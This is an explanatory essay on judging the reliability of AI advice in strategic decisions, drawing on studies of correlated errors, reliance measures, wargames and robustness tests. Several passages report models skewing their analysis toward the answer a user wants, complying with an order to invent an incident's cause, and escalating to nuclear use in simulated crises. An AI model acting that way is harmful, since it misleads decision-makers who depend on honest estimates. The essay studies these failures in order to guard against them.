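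A majority vote among models can also be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The comparison favors the single model a little, since the vote included weak models and nobody knows which model is best until after the test. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there is no way to tell which one.

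Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. So as models improve, the mistakes that remain may be harder to catch by asking another model.

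An officer's own opinion can overlap with the tool's too. She may already suspect a ship because it switched off its transponder, and the tool may have flagged it for the same reason. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat such advice as independent of what they already know. The benefit of the advice is then the value of the new information it adds, minus the harm from counting shared evidence twice. When the overlap is moderate and the AI system is weak, the harm exceeds the value, so the person would do better without the advice even though it is informative. When the overlap is high, advice never helps in the model, and the best arrangement is for the person to decide alone until the AI system is good enough that it should decide alone.

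That conclusion assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, a strong assumption about professionals with time to train. But the model shows why a system's score on its own is a poor guide to its value as an adviser. A system can also be worth more in combination with other evidence than alone. The tool's flag alone gives 6%, and the informant's report alone would give about 4%. With a threshold of 50%, neither could change the decision by itself, but together they would.

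### An opponent who learns

Unlike tumours screened by mammogram, smugglers adapt to avoid detection by changing their routes and paperwork. Suppose they work out what triggers the flags, and the tool now catches only 40% of illicit cargoes. Of the 200 illicit cargoes in every 100,000, 120 now go unflagged instead of 10. The chance that an unflagged cargo is illicit rises from about 1 in 9,700 to about 1 in 800, and the chance that a flagged cargo is illicit falls to about 2.6%.

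The coastguard may not notice. If officers investigate only flagged cargoes, they see only that they are finding fewer illicit ones, which is also what they would see if smuggling had fallen. They might even credit the tool's developers with deterring it.

Predictable reliance on a tool makes this kind of evasion worthwhile. If the coastguard lets through every ship the tool doesn't flag, a smuggler only has to fool the tool. Researchers study this problem as strategic classification, in which people change what a classifier can observe about them to get a better result, without changing what it is meant to detect. In the standard model, each person chooses the disguise whose benefit most exceeds the effort and expense it requires.

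One remedy is to vary the check. Suppose the coastguard has a second, equally good tool that measures how low ships sit in the water, and smugglers can fool either tool but not both at once. If officers toss a coin for each ship to decide which tool to use, the smugglers' disguise works only half the time, and the coastguard flags 67.5% of illicit cargoes on average instead of 40%. Geary and Gouk (2025) prove a general version of this in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. If the best single classifier still makes errors, and two classifiers tie for best but people can't game both at once, choosing between them at random does better than always using either. This holds even if smugglers know the odds, as long as they don't know the result of the toss. The proof assumes that people's preferred disguise also causes the most errors, which is reasonable for smugglers but less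 so for honest loan applicants tidying up their forms.

Running both tools on every ship would catch more. If their errors are independent, a cargo disguised against one tool escapes both only 3% of the time (0.6 × 0.05), but the share of lawful ships with at least one flag roughly doubles, to 5.9%. If the tools share a weakness, much of the gain disappears. Using different kinds of checks therefore matters more than using many, because checks as different as a dog, an informant and a weighbridge share few weaknesses that a smuggler could exploit.

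Game theorists reached a similar conclusion long before LLMs. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that games between inspectors and violators typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise. If customs never searched ships, everyone would smuggle, but if it searched every ship, nobody would smuggle and the searches would be wasted.

Random checks also show whether the tool still works. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that investigating only the insurance claims a model ranks as most suspicious can stop the model from learning what fraud looks like. It proposes choosing claims at random, but giving more suspicious claims a higher chance of being chosen. But when illicit cargoes are this rare, learning is slow. Checking one unflagged ship in a hundred would mean about 970 checks per 100,000 cargoes. Those checks would find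 about one illicit cargo after the smugglers had adapted, and usually none before. Because wrongful boardings are so damaging here, the random checks would have to be less intrusive than boarding.

### Two ways to lose

Suppose the officers have used the tool for a year and want to know whether they rely on it too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance using only the cases where the person and the AI system disagree. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the system. This is a better measure than how often the officers followed wrong advice, because following advice that was probably right is sensible even when it turns out wrong.

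Suppose the officers' decisions differed from the tool's recommendations on 100 cargoes, and somebody later established which were right. The tool was right in 90% of the 60 cases from familiar waters and 25% of the 40 from unfamiliar waters. Always following the tool would have given 64 correct decisions, and never following it 36. The better of these is the baseline. Following the tool in familiar waters and the officers elsewhere would have given 84, which is the benchmark. Combining the two could therefore add at most 20 correct decisions to the baseline.

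The officers followed the tool 70 times, 50 in familiar waters and 20 in unfamiliar ones, and got 66 decisions right. Ideally, they would have followed it 60 times and got 84 right, so they relied on it too much. If they had followed it in the best 70 cases, they would have got 79 right. Relying on it too much therefore lost them 5 correct decisions (84 − 79), and failing to tell good advice from bad lost them 13 (79 − 66). Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss.

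Telling the officers to trust the tool less would address only the smaller problem. If they had followed it in exactly 60 randomly chosen cases, their reliance loss would have been zero, but they would have got only about 53 right, fewer than if they had followed it every time. The full measure uses payoffs instead of counting correct decisions, so a wrongful boarding could count four times as much as a missed cargo.

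The distinction changes how to read published experiments. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were, and suggested that the system's explanations didn't help because people relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did over-rely, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the system's answers to accept. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was so much better than the participants that even the best possible combination of their judgments and the system's would barely have beaten the system alone.

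The main estimates assume that an ideal decision-maker could have predicted every observed outcome, which sets the benchmark too high and probably inflates discrimination loss. The team reports that a more cautious method led to the same conclusions. The measure also assumes that the person must choose one of two answers, so it doesn't fit an officer who hears two estimates and settles on something in between.

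### When nobody has measured the reliability

Somebody has to supply the numbers for these calculations, and a vendor's accuracy figure isn't enough because it doesn't separate missed cargoes from false flags. A broken tool that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8% of cargoes, compared with 97% for the tool in the example.

A coastguard could estimate both error rates by searching a random sample of ships, but nobody can do that for blockades. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that measures like Guo's only work for "small-world" problems, in which the goals, options and possible outcomes are known. Open-ended decisions usually have no known right answer, and the advice may change what the person wants, and so the standard for judging it.

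The formulas can't produce a trustworthy probability from invented inputs. Writing "likelihood ratio: 8" beside a system that nobody has tested makes a guess look like a measurement. But the formulas can still be used in reverse, to find out how good the advice would have to be. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack and would mobilise at 50%. The advice would need a likelihood ratio of 9 to raise her estimate to 50%. Her staff can then ask whether there is any reason to believe that the system is nine times as likely to give this warning when an attack is coming as when it isn't. If the most they can defend is a range from 1 to 10, the chance of attack is between 10% and 53%. The advice then doesn't settle whether to mobilise, and anyone who mobilises because of it is relying on the top of the range.

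The same calculation is discouraging for the cargo tool. To justify boarding on a flag alone, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 2,000. Even if it still caught 95% of illicit cargoes, it could wrongly flag no more than about one lawful cargo in 2,100. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing it on roughly 6,300 lawful cargoes without a single false flag.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the minister is considering the right options. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. It correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker could also have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience. A minister choosing between mobilising and doing nothing may likewise have overlooked the option of phoning the other side, and a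 better estimate of the chance of attack wouldn't correct that oversight.

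## Where AI systems are reliable in strategic work and where they fail

Researchers have measured how AI systems perform on smaller problems in which, as in a minister's, the question is vague, the boss has a known preference, or the opponent changes course. She still can't look up whether a system is nine times as likely to warn of an attack when one is coming as when none is. The test results vary so much between tasks that an overall accuracy score is of little use. They also date quickly, because companies have released stronger models since the newest one in the studies below, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from early 2026. The exact figures therefore matter less than what raised or lowered them.

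### Clear rules and quick feedback

LLMs do well when the goal and options are clear and feedback is immediate. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychology tests. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks without knowing what they pay. Two decks pay well at first but lose money over time, while the other two pay less but come out ahead. All five models chose the profitable decks more often than people did, and four came close to the results of standard algorithms for this kind of problem.

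In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players know the odds. A coin lies in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet a share of their points on the colour of its box. The models almost always picked the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was six to four. Three models outscored people and GPT-4o matched them, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, which bet very little, did worse.

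For strategy, the size of the bets matters more than the scores. People bet cautiously at six to four and much more at nine to one. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds. This gives a high expected score but is a terrible way to handle something irreplaceable. Suppose a player has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet and stakes 90% of everything he owns each time. After three wins and two losses, the expected result of five bets, he has about 7% of what he started with (1.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.07). If he had staked 20% each time, he would be 11% up.

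The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may bet differently. The card game also gives feedback after every draw, which strategic settings don't.

Military planning is closer to strategy. The Nellis Air Force Base test described earlier was DASH-3, the third in a series of US Air Force trials. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the 97% viability rating for the best machine solutions, but the 48% rating for human plans in general. It would be fairer to compare the best software with the best planners, or typical software with typical planners.

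According to Breaking Defense (2026), the officer in charge said his team saw no hallucinations (facts that an AI system has made up). In the previous trial, DASH-2, however, not all of the software's plans were viable. The software produced 1.25 plans a second, while people produced one every 5.3 minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). An official described the software's errors as subtle, such as not considering which sensor suits the weather. If an officer needed a minute to check each plan, checking ten seconds of the software's output would take over 12 minutes.

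The improvement in DASH-3 may be due to better software, the vendor's cleaned-up data or an easier problem. The two-week trial is good evidence that software can find workable plans when the constraints are known and the inputs are sound. It doesn't show how well the software would work with late or contradictory reports, and the figures don't apply to a general chatbot asked for a plan.

### Ambiguous questions

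Leaders rarely state their constraints as clearly as a fuel limit. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 business problems written for the study. Each problem contained three types of ambiguity, such as an undefined target or two conflicting goals, and the models had to identify those three from a list of four.

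The models identified between 83% (DeepSeek) and 96% (Gemini) of the ambiguities. Naming three of the four types at random would score 75% on average, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The scores imply that Gemini got all three types right on 26 of the 30 problems and DeepSeek on 15, compared with seven or eight for guessing. All four models did worst on ambiguous wording. For example, an order to review "all new and underperforming channels" could mean only channels that are both new and underperforming, or every channel that is either new or underperforming.

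Three management academics then answered Gemini's clarifying questions. Gemini gave advice on each problem before and after receiving the answers, and Claude graded the advice from 1 to 5. The score for respecting constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, and the scores for soundness and justification also rose. Part of the gain in respecting constraints was to be expected, since Gemini could hardly respect constraints it hadn't yet been told about. But the score for how actionable the advice was didn't change significantly, so a manager can't tell from a crisp plan with deadlines whether the model understood the question.

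In one problem, test users were becoming attached to a company's AI companion. Gemini recommended usage limits and warnings both before and after the clarification. Its first answer included a guess about how a coming safety summit would affect regulation, while its second relied on the experts' answer that the summit would restrict addictive designs. In a real company, that answer would also be a guess. A manager can explain what she means by "broad market adoption", but she can only guess at future events, and a model that receives her guess as a fact will base its plan on it.

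The grades also need some caution. When 16 practising managers rated the advice on ten of the problems, Claude's grades put it in roughly the same order as their average ratings, but were about a point lower. Both the grades and the ratings measure how good the advice looks to a reader, and nobody carried any of it out.

### Questions that reveal the wanted answer

Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested the same models for sycophancy by giving them three flawed orders. One concerned a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide, and defined broad adoption as 100 users in the first month. Another required a company to move half of its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. The last told the model to invent the cause of an incident so that a client could get its report early.

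Claude objected to all three orders, and DeepSeek went along with all three. GPT-5.1 and Gemini accepted the absurd target but refused to fake the report. Gemini objected to the order about bottles, while GPT-5.1 pointed out the problem and then tried to make the goals workable. The study counts GPT-5.1's answer as a weak challenge, but a manager might have found it the most useful. The order isn't strictly impossible, since the company could find new bottle customers. With one order of each kind, the test consists of 12 answers, which is enough to show that models differ but too few to rank them.

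A user's preference can affect a model's analysis without anyone noticing. Allen and Peterson (2026) tested this in a working paper, *Intelligence Without Integrity*, using invented data so that they knew the right answer. The data covered five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. The mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and left the others unchanged, for an average rise of about 4.2% by the end. Fourteen models analysed the data. Some requests asked neutrally whether hospitals raise prices after merging, while others began "I want to show that" they do, or that they don't. With repeated runs and a second version of the data relabelled as shops, the experiment produced 2,160 responses.

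The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often changed their estimates the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show no price rise, even though the data was the same. Allen and Peterson suggest that an analyst who knows more methods has more ways to reach the answer a client wants. Developers also train models on people's ratings, which may reward agreeable answers. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

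The evidence that the shift is linked to capability is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Fourteen models from four companies is a small sample, and the paper measures each shift relative to the model's own neutral estimate, so the shift is hard to interpret if that estimate was poor. A sceptic could also say that "I want to show" is a request for advocacy and that the models complied. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present the user's case favourably without changing its estimate. That reply seems right for a decision-maker, because she needs the estimate. Allen and Peterson don't claim that the result extends to unstructured judgement or to dealings with opponents, which make up much of strategy.

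When a question shows which answer the asker wants, the unwelcome answer is stronger evidence than the welcome one. Suppose a chief executive asks a model to show that a merger won't raise prices. The model reports no rise in 95% of cases where there is none, but also in 60% of cases where there is one (these numbers are invented). The welcome answer is only about 1.6 times as likely if prices won't rise as if they will, so it should hardly change her mind. The model reports a rise in 40% of cases where there is one and 5% of cases where there isn't, so the unwelcome answer is 8 times as likely if prices will rise as if they won't.

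### The same question asked again

A model may also change its answer for no apparent reason. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The study varied the country that the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 questions. Each question was asked five times, with the options in random order.

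The options in the crisis scenarios were to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear force. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of crisis questions, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of crisis questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Agreement was 99% on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no.

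The models could have had clear preferences and still produced the 43% figure. A model that picks one option 84% of the time and another 16% of the time will give five matching answers only about 42% of the time (0.84⁵ + 0.16⁵ ≈ 0.42). Someone who asks such a model once will usually get its main recommendation, but can't tell whether they got the less common one. Some variation may not be a fault, since human experts might also split on a close call. The study has no expert answers for comparison.

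A model can be consistent and still give unsafe advice. Gemini's answers were the most consistent in crises, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats or use far more often than most models, but 78% of those recommendations were on questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers.

Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31% of crisis answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ and the models often reasoned from them. But staff who have a model play North Korea in an exercise can't easily tell how much of the model's behaviour comes from the country's doctrine and how much from its reputation. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear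 strike had less effect than changing the country. It raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, with no significant change for the other five models.

In a small follow-up, the team added "None of the above" to some questions. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating on conditions. Without that extra choice, a model may give a clear answer even if it would have proposed an option that the question left out.

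The set-up around a model can also affect how stable its behaviour is. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Letting the players exchange a sentence before each round made cooperation less erratic in most cases. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so this may not work as well with those.

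### Simulated crises

Wargames show how a model behaves when an opponent responds, though the early results are now dated. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, most models escalated, often suddenly. Lamparth and colleagues reported the same year that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with newer models at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more drastic one.

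Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which means at least alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games. Claude crossed the game's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Some of these crossings may have been threats of a strategic strike, which rank above that threshold. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

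GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers. Repetition may explain some of the difference. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn gives about a 28% chance of at least one nuclear choice over 16 turns. The role probably matters too, since Payne's models played leaders who could win or lose, while Jensen's recommended a single action to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in that role, although its predecessor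 crossed the tactical threshold in most of Payne's games.

If the role matters this much, a model's play in a wargame may be weak evidence of how a leader would use its advice. A leader can ask for other options, consult other people or ignore the model. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice questions don't approximate real use, and that a system with its own instructions and documents may behave differently from the models they tested.

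This is a good reason not to treat the games as predictions, for example by concluding that a government advised by GPT-5.2 has a 64% chance of using nuclear weapons in a crisis. But the games can reveal faults that would matter in an adviser. If a deadline makes a model's choices more drastic, a staff officer who mentions a deadline in a question may get more drastic options. If a model never proposes a concession, the leader may receive a list of options without one and not notice. The owner of a deployed system can check it for both faults. Games between models can't show whether these faults would change a leader's decision, because that depends on how people respond to advice.

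### Forecasts and planted evidence

The models' predictions in Payne's games are more relevant to advice than their moves. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next action were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000, and Gemini's by 149. The models relied heavily on how the opponent had behaved, which worked until the opponent changed its behavior. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign on the next move.

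Payne describes a second game as a similar failure, which seems harsh because Gemini's forecast of its opponent's decision was about right. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 had apparently chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

Forecasting real events is a different task. The comparison of three models on 568 forecasting questions, described earlier, shows how much their errors overlap but not how accurate current models are. To judge that, a minister would need a recent score for the model she uses, tested on questions like hers.

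GPT-5.2's long restraint had the same effect as planted evidence, whether or not GPT-5.2 planned it, because Gemini drew a reasonable conclusion from a record its opponent had created. Real opponents can also use decoys, false reports and altered databases. A system that summarises documents often has no other information about the events they describe, so it may repeat a false report as fluently as a true one. Asking it again, or asking another company's model that reads the same files, doesn't help.

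More reports can make the problem worse. Three reports that repeat one source should count only once, as should the cargo tool's flag and the LLM that echoed it. If the enemy would have planted that source whether or not an attack was coming, the reports shouldn't change the estimated odds of an attack. The system's summary might read the same either way, so the analyst needs to know where each report came from.

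The vendor had prepared the inputs for DASH-3, and Allen and Peterson's hospital data was noisy but had not been deliberately falsified. These results are therefore little help in predicting how a system will perform when an opponent can tamper with what it reads, though its scores will probably be no higher.

### What to expect from different tasks

A single decision usually combines several kinds of task. Planning a blockade involves ship schedules and fuel, but also a vague political aim, a leader with a preference and an opponent who will react. Staff can ask an AI system about each part separately and rely on some answers more than others. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the studies above.

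| Feature of the task | Reliability to expect | Main evidence and models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal, known options, quick feedback | High, often better than people | Li and colleagues: five models from 2024 and early 2025 | Results for newer models, and for losses that one can't recover from |
| Plans within known constraints, using clean data | High for the best software, with subtle errors possible | DASH-3 (Air Force Test Center) and DASH-2 (Breaking Defense): software in 2025 trials | Tests with messy data and an enemy who responds |
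| Vague aims or missing facts | Moderate, and better after clarification | Ozturk Birim and colleagues: advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whether the advice works in practice |
| A flawed premise in the request | Varies by model | Ozturk Birim and colleagues: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A larger test, since this one had 12 answers |
| A request that reveals the wanted answer | Low when the answer is welcome, higher when it isn't | Allen and Peterson: 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Tests on open-ended judgement |
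| A choice of how far to escalate | Unstable, with no answer key | Jensen and colleagues: eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Expert answers to the same questions |
| Predicting an opponent | Fair while the opponent is consistent, poor when it changes course | Payne: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Tests against human opponents |
| Forecasting real events | Unknown without a recent score | The 568-question comparison: GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | Accuracy of the model in use on similar questions |
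| Data that an opponent could have planted | Low until someone has checked the provenance | Reasoning from how these systems work, without a measured rate | Error rates under deliberate deception |

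## Testing a recommendation when the right answer is unknown

Ratings like these describe kinds of task, but a decision-maker usually has to accept or reject a single recommendation. Suppose a board asks an AI system whether to enter a market before a rival does, and the system has been right on 80% of similar questions. If the board knows nothing else, its best estimate that this recommendation is right is 80%. But if the board needs to be at least 85% sure before acting, it would have to reject every such recommendation, including the good ones.

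A model's average accuracy can hide large differences in how reliable it is under different conditions, so the board needs a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. The candidates that are easiest to obtain are the model's stated confidence and whether it gives the same answer when asked twice.

### Confidence and consistency

A model's stated confidence is a weak sign that its answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it or said "I don't know". When a random right answer was compared with a random wrong one, the right answer had the higher rating only 51% to 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The ratings usually predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better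 than they predicted whether the answer was right. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers at 100 out of 100, although all four models got fewer than half of the questions right.

The probabilities that a model computes for each possible answer did better, at 62% to 80%, but users of many commercial systems can't see them.

Getting the same answer when a question is repeated is also weaker evidence that the answer is right than it seems. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which members of a graduate course asked OpenAI models hard science questions, 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. Its majority answer was right on 52% of those questions, compared with 48% of all questions. High agreement was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the answer was right as when it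 was wrong. A follow-up on 48 questions implies a ratio of about 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, which repeated its answers more often. These ratios are rough, because some of the questions may have faulty answer keys and GPT-4.1 is an old model.

Asking a model the same question again can't catch an error it repeats every time, and better models may not solve this problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when a model gives the same wrong answer in all of 15 further runs. Among the 2024 models they tested, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from run to run than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors. If newer models follow the same pattern, a growing share of their errors will be self-consistent.

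Asking a different model may catch some of the errors that a model repeats every time. When one model in that study made such an error, a larger one from another company made the same error in every run only 9.6% of the time. This is more encouraging than the evidence on shared errors described earlier, but it leaves out errors the second model repeated in only some runs, and the questions were about trivia and school science. On Ding's harder multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14, and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them.

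### The reliance certificate

A more thorough check also changes the question. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) define epistemic warrant as the range of situations over which a recommendation has support. They adapt the idea from philosophers who think a belief is better supported if it would still be true in slightly different circumstances. Nobody can observe warrant directly, so they estimate it with a reliance certificate, a record of how a model's choice between two options holds up under four tests.

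T0 repeats the same prompt. T1 rewords the prompt without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better. T2 makes the situation more specific, and T3 makes it broader or moves to a related one. If the original question is about managers, a T2 version might ask about HR managers. A T3 version might ask about all employees, or about HR employees, a group that overlaps with managers.

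In the main version of the procedure, software records the model's answer, repeats the prompt ten times, and then tries about four rewordings, eight more specific situations and eight broader or related ones. These roughly 31 queries cost very little. The model fails a test if its answer reverses even once, and the earliest failed test sets the level.

| Earliest test with a reversal | Level of warrant | What to find out before relying on the recommendation |
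|---|---|---|
| T0 (same prompt) or T1 (reworded prompt) | None | Whether there is any basis for it |
| T2 (more specific situation) | Conditional | Which specific situation applies |
| T3 (broader or related situation) | Basic | Whether the decision extends beyond the situation described |
| No reversal | Strong | Nothing further about its scope, according to the tests |

As Vardi and Sedoc point out, a model may reverse its recommendation at T0 because the two options are close, which a decision-maker would want to know. A reversal therefore isn't necessarily a fault in the model. A model can also pass T0 without always giving the same answer. One that picks the same option 95% of the time will pass ten repeats about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

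### A market-entry example

Suppose a maker of electric bikes asks an LLM whether to enter the Polish market this spring, ahead of its rival, or wait a year. The model recommends entering this spring. (The firm and all the results are invented.)

The model gives the same recommendation in all ten repeats, so it passes T0. It also passes T1, because its answer still favours entering when staff list waiting first and when they ask which option would be the bigger mistake. If it had switched when they swapped the options, its recommendation might have depended only on their order. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 of the science questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of them.

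For T2, the staff write eight more specific versions. The model still recommends entering if the rival has more cash or if dealers demand exclusive contracts, but it recommends waiting if Poland is about to change its battery safety rules. Because the recommendation reverses in one of the eight versions, it has conditional warrant.

This is the result that could change the decision, because it identifies a fact the firm can check by phoning the regulator. If new rules are due in the autumn, the firm might have to certify its bikes twice, which is a good reason to wait. If no change is planned, the staff can add that to the question and run the tests again.

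T3 can't change the level once the recommendation has failed T2, but it may still be useful. If the model recommends waiting when asked about entering three countries at once, that doesn't weaken the case for Poland, but the board shouldn't use the original recommendation next year to justify a regional expansion.

The example worked only because someone thought of the battery rules. Vardi and Sedoc used an LLM to write the variations, but suggest that organisations could add their own based on what they know about the decision. Leaving out relevant variations can only make warrant look stronger than it is. In a strategic setting, the variations should include the other side's possible responses, such as the rival cutting its prices by a third on the day the firm arrives.

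Vardi and Sedoc also insist that people judge whether a variation is reasonable without considering whether it changes the recommendation. Otherwise, a manager who wants to enter Poland could dismiss new battery rules as far-fetched after seeing that they change the recommendation. It is safer to agree on the variations before running the tests.

### How well the certificate works

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 questions covering 22 topics from public chatbot conversations. Each question had two options and no easily verified answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made recommendations without warrant on 25 questions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so on 81.

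To check the variations, 18 people compared 24 of them with the original questions. A majority classified 23 of the 24 as intended. People recognised the more specific versions 98% of the time, the rewordings 79%, and the broader or related versions 72%.

A second set of 40 questions tested whether the certificate gives the right level. Experts in fields such as hiring and sourcing wrote or checked the questions, and each question had an expected level set in advance. For all six models, the average level from the certificate rose or stayed the same as the expected level rose. The trend was statistically significant for all but GPT-4.1 nano, whose recommendations had no warrant on 36 of the 40 questions.

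The certificate was less accurate on individual questions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in this test, it gave the expected level 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random assignment. A board has one recommendation to judge, so a 40% chance of the wrong level matters more to it than a good average trend.

More encouragingly, on the 30 questions for which experts had identified a better option, every model recommendation that had any warrant matched the experts' choice. But these questions were written to have a better option, and a real strategic decision may not have one that experts agree on.

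Vardi and Sedoc also compared warrant with human consensus, reasoning that people should agree more about recommendations that hold in more situations. They recruited 63 people online, and about 21 of them answered each of the 100 questions. For six of the seven models, the rank correlation between warrant and agreement was between 0.37 and 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The relationship remained after allowing for how long people took to answer, a rough measure of difficulty. T1 and T2 accounted for most of the relationship. Adding T3 made no significant difference for any model, perhaps because few recommendations reached T3 and then failed it.

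The certificate often adds information to stated confidence, but how much depends on the model. GPT-5.4 mini's confidence explained 15% of the variation in human agreement, and adding warrant raised this to 30%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, adding warrant raised it from 20% to 23%, which was not a significant increase. Warrant alone explained about 17% for Sol, so one question about its confidence predicted agreement slightly better than the whole certificate did. This doesn't contradict Kumaran, who compared confidence with correct answers rather than with human agreement.

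Nobody has yet shown that people make better decisions with the certificate. Vardi and Sedoc leave that question to future research, and say that the certificate alone shouldn't determine whether to act. The same result might be enough to justify a trial in one city but not a new factory.

### A model that is wrong every time

The main objection is that a model can pass every test and still be wrong, and comparing it with human opinion may not reveal the error, because people can be wrong too. One of the 100 questions asked whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. The agreement score implies that 22 people split 14 to 8, so at least eight must have chosen solar.

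Human agreement and a model's consistency may also have the same cause. LLMs learn from what people write, so a popular misconception could make both a model consistent and its users unanimous. We would expect the certificate to correlate with consensus if it measured how well justified the advice is, but also if it partly measured how conventional the advice is. Vardi and Sedoc used consensus because these questions have no answer key, and they don't claim that consensus shows the recommendations are correct.

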